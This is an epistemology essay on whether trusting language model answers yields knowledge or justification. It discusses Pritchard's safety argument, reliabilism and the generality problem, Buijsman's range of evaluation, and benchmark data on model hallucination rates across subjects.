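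That evidence is about how people treat robots, and people can be mistaken. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, hold that testimony makes sense only among beings who are subject to human social norms. A doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame, but a broken speedometer doesn't. They also draw on Bernard Williams's point that a person can believe one thing and assert another without anything having gone wrong, whereas a machine built to state what it has computed would be malfunctioning if it stated something else.

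Whether a model counts as a testifier or an instrument matters most for blame and the burden of proof. If its answers are testimony, a non-reductionist may say that users can believe them by default. If it is an instrument, users need positive reasons to think it works, as they do with a watch. Some philosophers also hold that a speaker's personal assurance helps to justify the hearer's belief, and it is doubtful that a model can give one. But Lackey has a good objection to this view even for human speakers. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and an eavesdropper who knows the friend as well as you do overhears, only you have received an assurance, yet the eavesdropper's belief seems just as well supported as yours.

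Whether a model's answer counts as testimony does not settle whether users can gain knowledge from it. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has good grounds to believe the announcement. Calling a model an instrument does not settle how far to rely on it. A thermometer measures one thing and its maker can test it across its whole scale, but a model answers questions on many subjects, and a test on one may reveal little about another.

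Freiman proposes a new category, AI-testimony, for statements that an AI system generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a human's. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge from such a statement if it is also true. This is too broad as written, because the definition doesn't mention reliability. If a model correctly guessed the birthday of a user's cousin, the user would gain knowledge. Freiman may have meant only to describe a way people can gain knowledge, and to leave the question of how good it is to other theories.

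Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories of this kind help answer the questions that matter, such as when to defer to a system. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. This can be useful if we don't carry over assumptions about people that are false of models, such as that someone who speaks expertly on one topic will know the limits of their knowledge on another.

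### Pritchard's argument

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in the journal *Synthese* in August 2026, argues that nobody gains knowledge simply by trusting generative AI, the kind of AI that includes language models. He accepts that these systems are generally reliable, in the sense that their answers are very probably right. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

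Knowledge requires safety, meaning that a person who knows something could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. A source can be right almost every time and still be unsafe, and generative AI is an unsafe source. So a person can't gain knowledge by trusting it with no other support.

He separates reliability from safety with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails to open whenever someone pulls the cord. No sensible person would trust it. He says skydivers carry a reserve parachute because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

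Pritchard's other example is a lottery ticket. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their ticket has lost will almost certainly be right. But Pritchard denies that they know it has lost, because only a few coloured balls would have had to fall differently for it to win. If they read the result in a respected newspaper, they do know, because the paper takes great care to print the right numbers. The belief that a given ticket has lost is more likely to be true than almost any newspaper story, so probability can't explain why only the newspaper reader knows.

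Pritchard uses hallucinations to argue that generative AI is unsafe. Models sometimes invent facts, and even sources to support them. When a user objects, the model usually withdraws the false statement at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that it was neither confused nor lying, since a liar would have stuck to the story. He calls the underlying fault "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. Models usually give true answers because they imitate how an expert would respond, but since nothing in them is concerned with truth, they can also easily give false ones in surprising ways.

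Pritchard's view allows that people can learn things with a model's help. A user who is alert to hallucinations and checks the answer can form a safe belief, because the belief then rests on more than the model's answer.

### Does knowledge require safety?

Many epistemologists accept a safety condition, and the lottery example helps explain why. Others reject it. Stephen Hetherington, who has debated the point with Pritchard in print, argues that knowledge can include luck. On his view, a true answer from an unsafe source might still give knowledge.

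The lottery example applies to language models because they normally choose each token by a weighted random draw. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly in 99 of 100 attempts. A user who asks once and gets a right answer is somewhat like the ticket holder, since a slightly different draw would have produced a wrong one.

The condition can be read more or less strictly. If a belief has to be true in every nearby case, a single unlucky draw rules out knowledge. Newspaper readers would then not know the result either, because a typing slip is also a small change. If the belief only has to be true in nearly all nearby cases, newspaper readers can know the result, but so, it seems, can the person who only considered the odds. Pritchard answers that a newspaper takes precautions, so a slip could not easily reach the reader. That seems right, and it suggests checking what would stop a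 model's bad draw from reaching the user. Sometimes nothing would, but in other cases the product runs the code it has written or looks up a figure before giving it.

The safety condition also applies to the user's belief, not to the source alone. Goldberg has described cases in which a speaker's belief is unsafe but the hearer's is safe. This might happen, for example, if a well-informed bystander would have corrected any mistake. Similarly, users could still form safe beliefs from an unreliable model if the product it is part of catches its errors. Pritchard might reply that these users are trusting more than generative AI. That is true, but it also means that his conclusion applies to fewer of the products people use.

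### Could a model easily be wrong about anything?

Pritchard's claim that generative AI is an unsafe source is the weakest part of his argument, because he applies it to every subject. Models easily go wrong about some subjects but not others. For example, they invent birthdays but rarely misspell common words. A user who learns from a good model how to spell "necessary" has a belief that could not easily have been false, whereas a belief about a cousin's birthday from the same model would be highly unsafe.

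Pritchard could answer that the errors are surprising, so a user can't tell which answers are safe. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the answers are unsafe. His condition requires that the belief could not easily have been false, whether or not the user knows this. The newspaper reader can meet it without having investigated the paper's proofreaders.

A stronger reply is that someone who trusts a model about everything uses a single method for both birthdays and spelling. Their belief about how to spell "necessary" would then come from a method that easily leads to false beliefs. The same reasoning would count against someone who believes everything in a good newspaper, including the horoscopes. Whether the reply succeeds depends on which cases count as the same method, which is the generality problem again.

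A pocket calculator has no concern for truth, yet its answers are very safe, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong. Indifference to truth makes a source unsafe only if nothing else keeps its answers true. How well training keeps a language model's answers true differs between arithmetic and biography.

A model's readiness to back down is also doubtful evidence of indifference. Training on what users like partly explains how a model responds to being challenged, and that response doesn't show how it produced its first answer. Anthropic's researchers found a default refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that looks more like a fallible way to separate known from unknown than like indifference, though the finding concerns one older model. OpenAI's newer model also abstained far more often than its older one, so developers can reduce whatever indifference models have.

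### Would human experts pass?

Pritchard says that experts make mistakes of another kind, because even when they get confused or occasionally deceive, they are keeping track of the truth as they see it. This may be a good reason to think better of experts, but it doesn't by itself show that their statements are safer, because safety depends on how easily errors occur, not on what causes them. A tired doctor could easily misremember a dose and give the wrong one, however much she cares about getting it right.

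The comparison is also uneven, because Pritchard considers experts speaking "within the domain of their expertise" but generative AI on everything anyone might ask it. A cardiologist asked about medieval land law would do badly too. A fair comparison would put the same questions to an expert and a model, and its result will differ by subject. Pritchard would presumably deny that a model has a domain of expertise because it is indifferent to truth everywhere, but a calculator is equally indifferent and does have one.

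Experts have advantages that reliability figures can miss. Many work in institutions that check what they say and hold them to account, and a good doctor will often refer a patient to someone else when a question is beyond their expertise. These safeguards are like the newspaper's. Where a model has no equivalent, Pritchard's contrast between models and human informants is much more convincing.

### The age of the evidence

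Pritchard's claims about knowledge and safety don't depend on which models are current, but his claim that generative AI is unsafe does. He supports it partly with the finding that imperceptible changes to an image can lead a system to misdescribe it, citing a 2019 paper that tested programs that sort pictures into categories, three years before ChatGPT appeared. One of his main sources for the claim that AI lacks understanding is also from 2019, though his sources on hallucination are from 2024 and 2025. He treats agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with tools) as a future development, although such systems were already in wide use when his paper appeared.

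None of this shows that current models are safe sources. They still invent things, and a fault described in a 2024 paper may persist. But a claim about how easily today's models go wrong needs measurements of those models in each subject, and Pritchard gives none. He allows that developers might one day make AI a safe source of information. If safety can vary by subject, they may already have done so for some subjects.

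### What checking adds

A check works like the reserve parachute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets one drug dose in 20 wrong, and that a pharmacist who reviews its answers misses one in 20 of those errors:

> 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

A wrong dose then gets past both only once in 400 times. On Pritchard's account, the important change is that two unrelated things would have to go wrong. If the pharmacist's reference book had the same error as the model's training text, that one error would get past both checks. A second model trained on similar text may be a poor check for the same reason.

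This allowance matters more when an answer is easier to check than to find. A programmer can run the code a model wrote, and a student who couldn't have found a proof may be able to follow one. A patient who wants to know whether a mole is dangerous has no comparable test at home. Once a dermatologist has examined the mole, the patient's knowledge comes from the dermatologist rather than the model.

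A good track record is harder to classify. Someone who has confirmed 500 of a model's Latin translations isn't trusting it blindly, and a local reductionist would regard their belief in the next translation as well supported. Pritchard could compare this record to the odds against winning the lottery, which make the belief that a ticket will lose likely to be true but not safe. But the best explanation of 500 correct translations may be that the model has learned Latin grammar well enough not to go wrong easily, whereas no number of losing tickets is evidence that the next one couldn't easily win.

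### Reliabilist defences

According to Goldman's process reliabilism, if a model is right often enough on a subject, believing its answers on that subject can be a reliable process, and so the beliefs can be justified. The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be safe. The same standard applies to believing a website, a witness or a chatbot.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (2023), Carter thinks this account works well for a system that diagnoses cancer. Such a system acquires an etiological function, which is one that a thing has because of its past success at something, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. The system's function is to represent whether a patient has cancer. If it does this well, people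 can appropriately trust it without supposing that it cares.

Carter doubts that Simion and Kelp's account extends easily to systems whose function isn't to represent anything. He argues that too many of them would count as untrustworthy under it. A chatbot's function is unclear. If developers keep a model because it calculates correctly, accuracy in calculation is arguably part of its function, but a model kept because people enjoy its conversation could fulfil its function perfectly while telling users falsehoods. The account therefore supports trust in a model most clearly when someone has selected it for accuracy.

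Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends models more narrowly. Hila argues that models can provide externalist justification, which comes from the reliability of a process whether or not the believer can explain it, by reliably passing on information that people have already established. But Hila holds that only internalist justification, which requires reasons the believer can reflect on, produces knowledge, and worries that people who settle for reliable answers will gradually stop understanding the reasons behind them.

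If knowledge always required understanding the reasons for a claim, patients would know very little about their medicines, no matter who told them. Hila avoids this result by letting people who can't assess a claim assess the reliability of its source instead. A patient could therefore meet the standard by finding out how well a model answers questions about drugs, though knowing how well it does on average across subjects would not help. Local reductionists require something similar of hearers.

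Reliabilists still have to explain lottery cases. Inferring from the odds that a ticket has lost is an extremely reliable way to form a true belief, yet most people would deny that it gives knowledge. A reliabilist can say that such a belief is justified but isn't knowledge, and may then have to say the same of beliefs based on some answers from a very reliable model. A justified belief is enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 99%, but someone about to tear up a lottery ticket should check the result first.

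## Over which questions should a model's reliability be measured?

Suppose a user asks a language model for the year of a minor treaty between two small states. The model correctly answers 1683, and the user believes it without checking. A reliabilist would ask how reliable the process behind that belief is. Any figure we give depends on which other answers we count along with this one.

### Goldman's theory of justification

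According to Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) argues that this also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief that it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

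Goldman defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs, such as experiences and earlier beliefs, into new beliefs. Sound reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so he requires reasoning and memory to be reliable only when they start from true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know the process is reliable. People often forget their evidence for a belief and can no longer defend it, but they are still justified if the evidence was good and memory preserved the belief.

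The user formed one belief on one occasion, and it was true. That single event has no reliability in this sense, because only a type of process, which can occur many times, can lead to true beliefs 80% of the time. The theory therefore needs a rule for choosing the type.

### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and is clearly justified in believing that it is a maple. The process that formed her belief belongs to endlessly many types, which differ in reliability. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and she went by the look of maple leaves, which is more reliable. Because she looked through a pane of glass, she also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable.

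The treaty answer also belongs to many types. The figures in this table are invented.

| Type | Share of true answers |
|---|---|
| An answer from this model | 92% |
| A history answer from this model | 88% |
| A date for an obscure event from this model | 55% |
| This model's answer to this very question, on this occasion | 100% |

All four figures can be correct at once. If justification requires a reliability of 80%, the user is justified according to the first two rows and unjustified according to the third. According to the last row, the user is perfectly justified, but only because the answer happens to be true. If the model had answered 1684, the figure in that row would have been 0%.

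A type can therefore be too broad or too narrow. "An answer from this model" groups the answer about the treaty with the one about the capital of France, although the user has much better support for one than for the other. "This question, on this occasion" covers a single case, so its reliability is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer was true.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose types by a principle rather than case by case to match our intuitions, give believable verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and stay true to reliabilism. The third condition rules out types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", because the quality of the evidence, rather than reliability, would then determine whether a belief is justified. They compare talk of "the relevant type" to the claim that horses of "the suitable type" win races. If we can identify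 the suitable horses only by seeing which ones won, we learn nothing about winning. They concluded that the problem looked insoluble and reliabilism hopeless.

Goldman noticed the problem in 1979. He suggested that a relevant process should accept inputs with any content, which would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts". He thought such beliefs would be unjustified even if the Pope were infallible. But the same restriction would exclude "believing whatever this model outputs". The treaty answer would then fall under an even broader process, such as drawing a conclusion from what one has read.

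### Choosing the type by what the user does

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that we classify a belief by the evidence it is based on. The user's evidence is that the model answered 1683. If we read the rule loosely, the type is believing what the model outputs because it outputs it, which is 92% reliable, so the user is justified. A second user who also considers that the treaty is obscure has different evidence, which may put that belief in the type that is 55% reliable. The less-informed user would then be better justified. Comesaña could reply that knowing about the obscurity gives the second user a reason for doubt.

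If we read the rule strictly, it holds both the claim and the evidence fixed. The year of a treaty never changes, so a belief, based on the model's answer, that this treaty dates from 1683 will always be true. Critics have raised this objection about any claim that stays true or stays false. Comesaña can answer it by also counting possible situations in which the two states made peace in another year, but then he has to explain which situations count.

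Another approach is to classify processes as people naturally do. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) draws on research about everyday categories. People who see a kitchen chair usually call it a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. Psychologists call this the basic level and explain it as a compromise between broad categories, which save effort, and narrow ones, which carry more information. Olsson expected people to agree similarly about how someone formed a belief. He proposed showing film scenes to two groups, asking one whether the characters' beliefs were justified and the other whether the characters had formed them reliably. The second group's answers should scatter if people have no shared way of choosing a type, but Olsson predicted that they would agree, because people would describe a character looking at a tree as "seeing a tree".

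In *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013), Martin Jönsson reported three experiments, two of which support the view that people name belief-forming processes at a basic level. People tended to answer that someone was seeing, hearing or speculating, and rarely mentioned finer conditions.

Most people would probably describe our user as having "asked a chatbot". That type covers every chatbot and every subject, so it is broader than "an answer from this model". The type might narrow as people learn where chatbots fail, but an answer about a treaty doesn't become less reliable because people have started to make a distinction. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, argues that theories like Olsson's explain people's judgments about justification, which may differ from the justification itself.

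Lyons would leave the classification to psychology. On his account, two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same algorithm produced them under the same parameters. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Consulting a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught in schools are three algorithms for multiplication. Parameters are psychological variables, such as attention and mood, that affect processing in a lawlike way. They allow Lyons to distinguish careful reasoning from the same reasoning while drunk. A difference in subject matter alone doesn't make the type of process different.

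The user reads, understands and accepts the model's answer about the treaty in the same way as its answer about the capital of France. Lyons's theory therefore puts both beliefs in one broad type, unless the user paid less attention to one answer or found it harder to believe. The treaty's obscurity isn't part of the type, because it didn't affect how the user processed the answer.

Lyons accepts this kind of result. He imagines someone who identifies all birds by a single algorithm and does not realise that she is much better with some species than with others. He concludes that, in at least some such cases, all her beliefs about birds are equally justified. That seems a reasonable judgement of how she thinks, but it does little to help anyone decide whether to rely on her about a particular bird.

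Lyons's theory might separate the two answers if the process includes what happens inside the model, and he leaves open whether a process can extend beyond one individual. He treats two abilities as using the same algorithm when it is impossible to damage the mechanism behind one without also losing the other. Researchers can test for this in a language model by disabling parts of it. Anthropic found that a signal for familiar names influences whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers, which suggests that not every question depends on the same internal parts. The finding doesn't show how many algorithms, in Lyons's sense, a model has.

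### Choosing the type by statistics

James Beebe's proposal, from 2004, comes closest to what the user needs, because it sorts cases by whatever affects their chance of being true. All cases of a type must first solve the same kind of problem, by the same algorithm, in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. That still leaves many candidates, including "using this algorithm on a Wednesday". Beebe removes the useless ones with a test of statistical relevance. Let P(true | T) be the probability that a belief is true if it comes from a process of type T. A further feature F is relevant when adding it changes that probability:

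> P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A type is homogeneous if no relevant feature would divide it further. The type that determines justification is the broadest homogeneous type to which the case belongs.

With the invented figures, whether a question is about an obscure date is relevant, because obscurity lowers the probability of a correct answer from 92% to 55%. The day it is asked is irrelevant if the figure for obscure dates is still 55% on Wednesdays. If nothing else makes a difference, Beebe's rule selects "a date for an obscure event", and the user is unjustified, which seems to be the right verdict.

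But something else always makes a difference. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule either selects no type or makes every true belief perfectly reliable. Suppose it selects a type T for the treaty answer, which is true. Let T+ contain just those cases of T in which the belief is true:

If T+ contains only the true answers in a type T, then P(true | T+) = 1. If P(true | T) < 1, belonging to T+ is a relevant feature, so T is not homogeneous. The rule selects only homogeneous types, so P(true | T) = 1 for any type it selects.

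The same argument works for a false answer, using the cases in which the belief is false, and gives a reliability of 0. Every type the rule can select is therefore always right or always wrong, so a lucky guess at a cousin's birthday would come from a perfectly reliable process.

Ignoring small differences doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose a feature counts as relevant only if it changes reliability by at least 20 percentage points. If a type is right 90% of the time, the subset of its cases that are wrong has a reliability of 0%, which is still a difference of 90 points. Dutant and Olsson show that the collapse follows for any cut-off below 50 points.

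A better repair is to exclude features that we can identify only by checking whether the belief was true. Dutant and Olsson reply with the example of a man who calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is bad, but it works well near maple trees, and the repair doesn't exclude that feature because we can tell he is near maple trees without checking whether his belief is true. Similarly, a language model that answered 1683 for every obscure treaty would be perfectly reliable over obscure treaties from 1683. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, accepts that Beebe's version fails but thinks a statistical solution is still possible.

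### Narrowing the count instead of the type

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman suggests keeping the process type broad and calculating its reliability over only some of its cases. The type can remain "believing what this system outputs", which fits the user's psychology. The range of evaluation, the set of cases used to calculate reliability, changes from one belief to the next. Defining a narrower type that covers only those cases would give the same number, but the type would then have to include differences that play no part in the user's thinking.

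He supports this with the example of programs that recognise objects in pictures. Almost every such program is unreliable over all possible inputs, since most arrangements of pixels are meaningless static and many programs label them anyway. They can also fail on realistic pictures. In a 2019 test, a program that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions misclassified 97% of possible poses, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Yet people seem to get justified beliefs from good programs used on suitable pictures. If so, the programs' performance on static and overturned buses can't always count against them.

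Buijsman restricts the range in two ways. The cases must have similar content, meaning that the system gives a similar output or ought to have given one. If a program reports a hammer, we count the pictures in which it reports hammers and also those in which it misses them. This matters because one study found image models good at hammers and teapots but poor at screens and printers. The inputs must also be similar to the actual input. The reliability of the belief is then:

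> cases in the range with a correct output / all cases in the range

To make "similar" precise, he points to the distance functions that computer scientists use. One of them, from a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature, after dividing each difference by how much that feature usually varies:

> distance = Σ |difference in feature k| / typical variation in feature k

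A feature's typical variation is the median distance of its values from their median. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 5 years in age and £6,000 in income. If the typical variation is 10 years for age and £12,000 for income, the distance between the applicants is 5/10 + 6,000/12,000 = 1. Without dividing by the typical variation, a difference of £5 would count as much as a difference of 5 years. The range would include plausible inputs within a chosen distance. For example, it could include a face with a slightly different nose but not one with a third eye.

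Lyons tests whether such a range can be too small with the example of someone who "multiplies" by adding. This person gets 2 × 2 right, because 2 + 2 is also 4, but no one would call the belief justified. Yet if the range contained only 2 × 2, the method would be perfectly reliable. Buijsman replies that we must choose the range for its similarity to the actual case, without looking at where the method succeeds, and that it must have a reasonable size. With whole numbers from 1 to 4, there are 16 multiplications, and adding gives the right answer to only one, about 6% of them.

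The range of questions can also be too broad. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. Accuracy was about 99% for white men but, in the worst case, 65% for darker-skinned women. In a population divided equally between those two groups, such a program would be right 82% of the time, which is not its accuracy for either group. On Buijsman's account, reliability is measured over similar faces, so a belief based on the program's answer can be justified for a photograph of a white man but not for one of a darker-skinned woman.

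High accuracy over the range still isn't enough if it is accidental. In an example from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, a woman called Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is in a region full of fake barns, but all the yellow buildings there are real barns, so her method works by luck. The gender classifier's success with white men was not accidental, because developers had trained it mostly on white men's faces. Buijsman leaves it to later work to explain fully when reliability is accidental.

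Safety also depends on nearby cases, but it allows hardly any false beliefs in them, whereas a process that is sometimes wrong can still produce a justified belief.

### Why normal use does not settle the range

Measuring reliability in normal circumstances would be simpler. Peter Graham has proposed that a belief-forming process should be reliable in the circumstances where it acquired its function. For example, some young birds recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. This works in a nest, and it seems unfair to count against the method the times a researcher fools them with painted cardboard.

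For an AI system, the corresponding circumstances might be those in its training data. But developers can leave normal circumstances out of that data. Researchers found that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a program read it as a speed limit sign, and others found that programs recognised soap in a bottle but not a bar of soap. If training data defined what is normal, those failures wouldn't count against the programs' reliability.

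The developers' intentions are no better a guide to which questions should count. A system would count as unreliable if overambitious developers intended it for tasks it can't do. Modest developers might exclude tasks the system turns out to be good at, as perhaps happened with OpenAI's GPT-3, whose range of abilities surprised its developers. Users surely don't lose their justification for believing a model's answers because its developers didn't plan for it to succeed at the task.

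We also can't rely on an everyday sense of what is normal. Nearly all the faces shown to the gender classifiers were normal, so using that standard would again give us the average that misdescribed both groups.

These standards are even less useful for chatbots, which are trained on text about a very wide range of subjects and offered as general assistants. It is normal to ask a chatbot about a minor treaty or the capital of France. Measuring reliability over the questions that come up in normal use would therefore take us back to something close to "an answer from this model".

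### What is a similar question?

Buijsman's account needs a way to measure the distance between inputs. Loan applications consist largely of numbers, which we can subtract from each other, but questions consist of words. Counting shared words is a poor measure of how close two questions are. "When did they sign the treaty?" and "When did they ratify the treaty?" differ by one word but can have different answers. "In what year did the two states make peace?" shares few words with the first question but may ask for the same year.

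A distance based on meaning would be better, although two questions can be close in meaning and differ greatly in difficulty. Software can turn sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about the year of a famous peace treaty is very similar to the user's question, but the model's training text probably contains its answer thousands of times.

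A further difficulty is that rewording a question can change a model's answer. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that might name Berlin as Germany's capital in one sentence and Hamburg in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that we word the treaty question in 20 ordinary ways and the model correctly answers 1683 to 12 of them. These are surely among the most similar cases there are, yet the model is right in only 60% of them. Buijsman applies this kind of test to slightly altered pictures and counts a program as unreliable if too many plausible alterations cause errors. By this standard, the user would be unjustified in believing the model's answer, even if their own wording produced the correct one.

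This seems right for someone who found that wording by chance. It is less convincing for an experienced librarian who has learned to word questions so that the model answers them correctly. Buijsman deliberately ignores which inputs a person is likely to use, and so would measure the librarian's belief against wordings she would never choose. The account could allow for her skill by treating her way of asking questions as part of the process.

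Similar content is also harder to define for text. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so collecting every case of "hammer" is easy, but a language model can output any sentence. If similar content means "this treaty dates from 1683", we count every treaty that the model dates to 1683 and every treaty that is actually from that year. This count would reveal a model that answers 1683 too often. If it means "this treaty dates from some year", we count many more cases. Neither choice guarantees cases of equal difficulty. Conee and Feldman note that ordinary people easily recognise a giraffe but mistake crocodiles for alligators, though "this is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" are the same sort of claim.

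Even the same question can belong with different cases at different times. Programs that forecast demand for goods were accurate until the pandemic changed what people bought. A model without web access may be right about who leads a country until the next election. The year of the treaty doesn't change, so we need a measure of similarity that takes time into account for some questions and not for others.

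### Who sets the distance?

Suppose that this model is right about 85% of treaties in general, 70% of treaties between small states and 55% of treaties that rarely appear in its training text. The user's treaty belongs to all three groups, and each is a group of similar questions. Someone has to decide which similarities matter and how far the range extends. Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large, so the generality problem becomes the problem of deciding how similar the questions must be.

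Buijsman wants us to choose the range without regard to reliability, as otherwise we could pick out only 2 × 2. But we care whether a treaty is obscure, and not whether its name begins with M, mainly because obscurity affects how often models are right. If we choose features because they predict errors, we move back towards Beebe's approach.

A sensible compromise would be to choose features based on what we know about how models learn, before looking at the answers in question. Facts that rarely appear in the training text give a model little to learn from, so we have a reason to separate obscure treaties from famous ones that doesn't depend on how the model did on this treaty. The same reason helps explain why success with famous treaties is no accident. Subject labels such as "history" are a weaker choice, since they may group questions that are not equally hard for a model. The proposal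 still doesn't determine an exact distance, so it only partly meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle.

We don't always need an exact distance. Dutant and Olsson observe that a reliabilist wouldn't need to single out one relevant type if the candidates were all reliable or all unreliable. The same applies to ranges. For the capital of France, we can include rewordings, other European capitals or capitals of well-known countries, and a good model will be highly reliable over each range, so we can reach a verdict without settling the distance. For the treaty, some figures are above the 80% requirement and others are below it. We should admit that the case is unclear, or report the figures separately, rather than choose a distance that makes it look settled.

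People who reject reliabilism have to make similar choices. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, considers someone who believes a claim because they know they reached it by a highly reliable way of reasoning. Any plausible theory has to allow that such a person can be justified, but their way of reasoning also falls under many types. Similarly, a user who reads that a model scored 92% on a test may conclude that its answer about the treaty is probably right. That user has, without noticing, chosen to treat the answer as the same type as the model's answers on the test.

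### Can a user be justified without seeing the boundary?

Two users might trust the same model in the same way. One asks about a famous peace treaty, on which the model is very reliable, and the other asks about a minor one. Both get a confident, correct answer, and neither knows that their questions are of different kinds. On Buijsman's account, the first user can be justified while the second is not.

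Goldman's theory allows this, because justification doesn't require the believer to know how reliable the process is. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* also defends a reliabilist view of algorithms, in contrast to approaches that justify an output by showing how the algorithm computed it. If users had to know exactly where a model becomes unreliable, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything it said. The same standard would make it hard to justify trusting our own memories, since most of us can't say exactly where they start to fail.

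Still, two people who behaved identically get different verdicts, which is uncomfortable. Buijsman answers that a belief can lack justification without the believer being at fault. Henderson and Horgan describe another character, Athena, who has long experience of real barns and doesn't know that she has entered the region of fakes. Buijsman accepts that if the region is large and varied enough to fill the range, she is not justified there, although trusting her eyes may be her only rational option. The second user is in much the same position.

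Lyons would give the two users the same verdict, as long as their own processing was the same. The disagreement is partly about what we use the word "justified" to assess. Lyons's verdict is more natural if we are judging how well a person handled the information they had. But if we want to know whether the answer has good enough support to act on, the users' identical behaviour is irrelevant, and Buijsman's range is closer to what we need.

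A user who suspects a boundary can look for it by asking the model about comparable treaties whose dates are in a reference book. Ten correct answers out of ten would be encouraging, but a model that was right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample may also overstate the model's reliability, because treaties that are easy to find in a reference book are probably less obscure than the one the user needs.

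## How much does accuracy differ between subjects, and why?

Ten treaties are too few to measure a model's reliability, but researchers can test dozens of models on thousands of questions in many subjects. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in 42 topics. On this test, models differ greatly in how much they know and how often they guess. Other studies show that a model can solve physics problems that would take an expert most of a day, yet guess at facts that are in reference books.

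### Measuring recall and guessing

The firm wrote the original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) using an automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system drew facts from authoritative sources in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It then removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models tested had no web access or other tools, and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A second model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure was 24.8, for example, a reply of 25 was partially correct.

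Besides accuracy, the firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

> hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. If a model with this rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong (0.59 × 40 = 23.6). With a rate of 4%, it would get fewer than two wrong.

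Leading models of late 2026 had both of these rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in November 2026 the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm also publishes a net score, correct answers minus incorrect answers per 100 questions. We can combine these figures to calculate how often a model's answers were wrong.

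| Model | Version of the test | Correct per 100 | Incorrect per 100 | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7% |

The last column leaves out partially correct answers. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate, but an answer from either model was more likely to be wrong than right. Haiku guessed less but also answered far fewer questions correctly. For a user who has already received an answer from a model, the last column matters more than the hallucination rate.

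A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual questions.

The 2025 and 2026 rows come from different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions and removed those that had become too easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These changes lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

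### Comparing subjects

In 2025, different models led in different subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, so someone who used overall scores to choose a model for scientific questions would have overlooked a fairly good one.

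These rankings compare models with each other on one subject. They don't show whether models are better at law than at health, because the firm publishes its results as colours scaled separately for each subject. The best model in law is green even if it gets most legal questions wrong. Percentages wouldn't show this either, because the question writer removed easy questions. A low score in health could mean that models know little about health, or that the remaining health questions were harder than those in other subjects.

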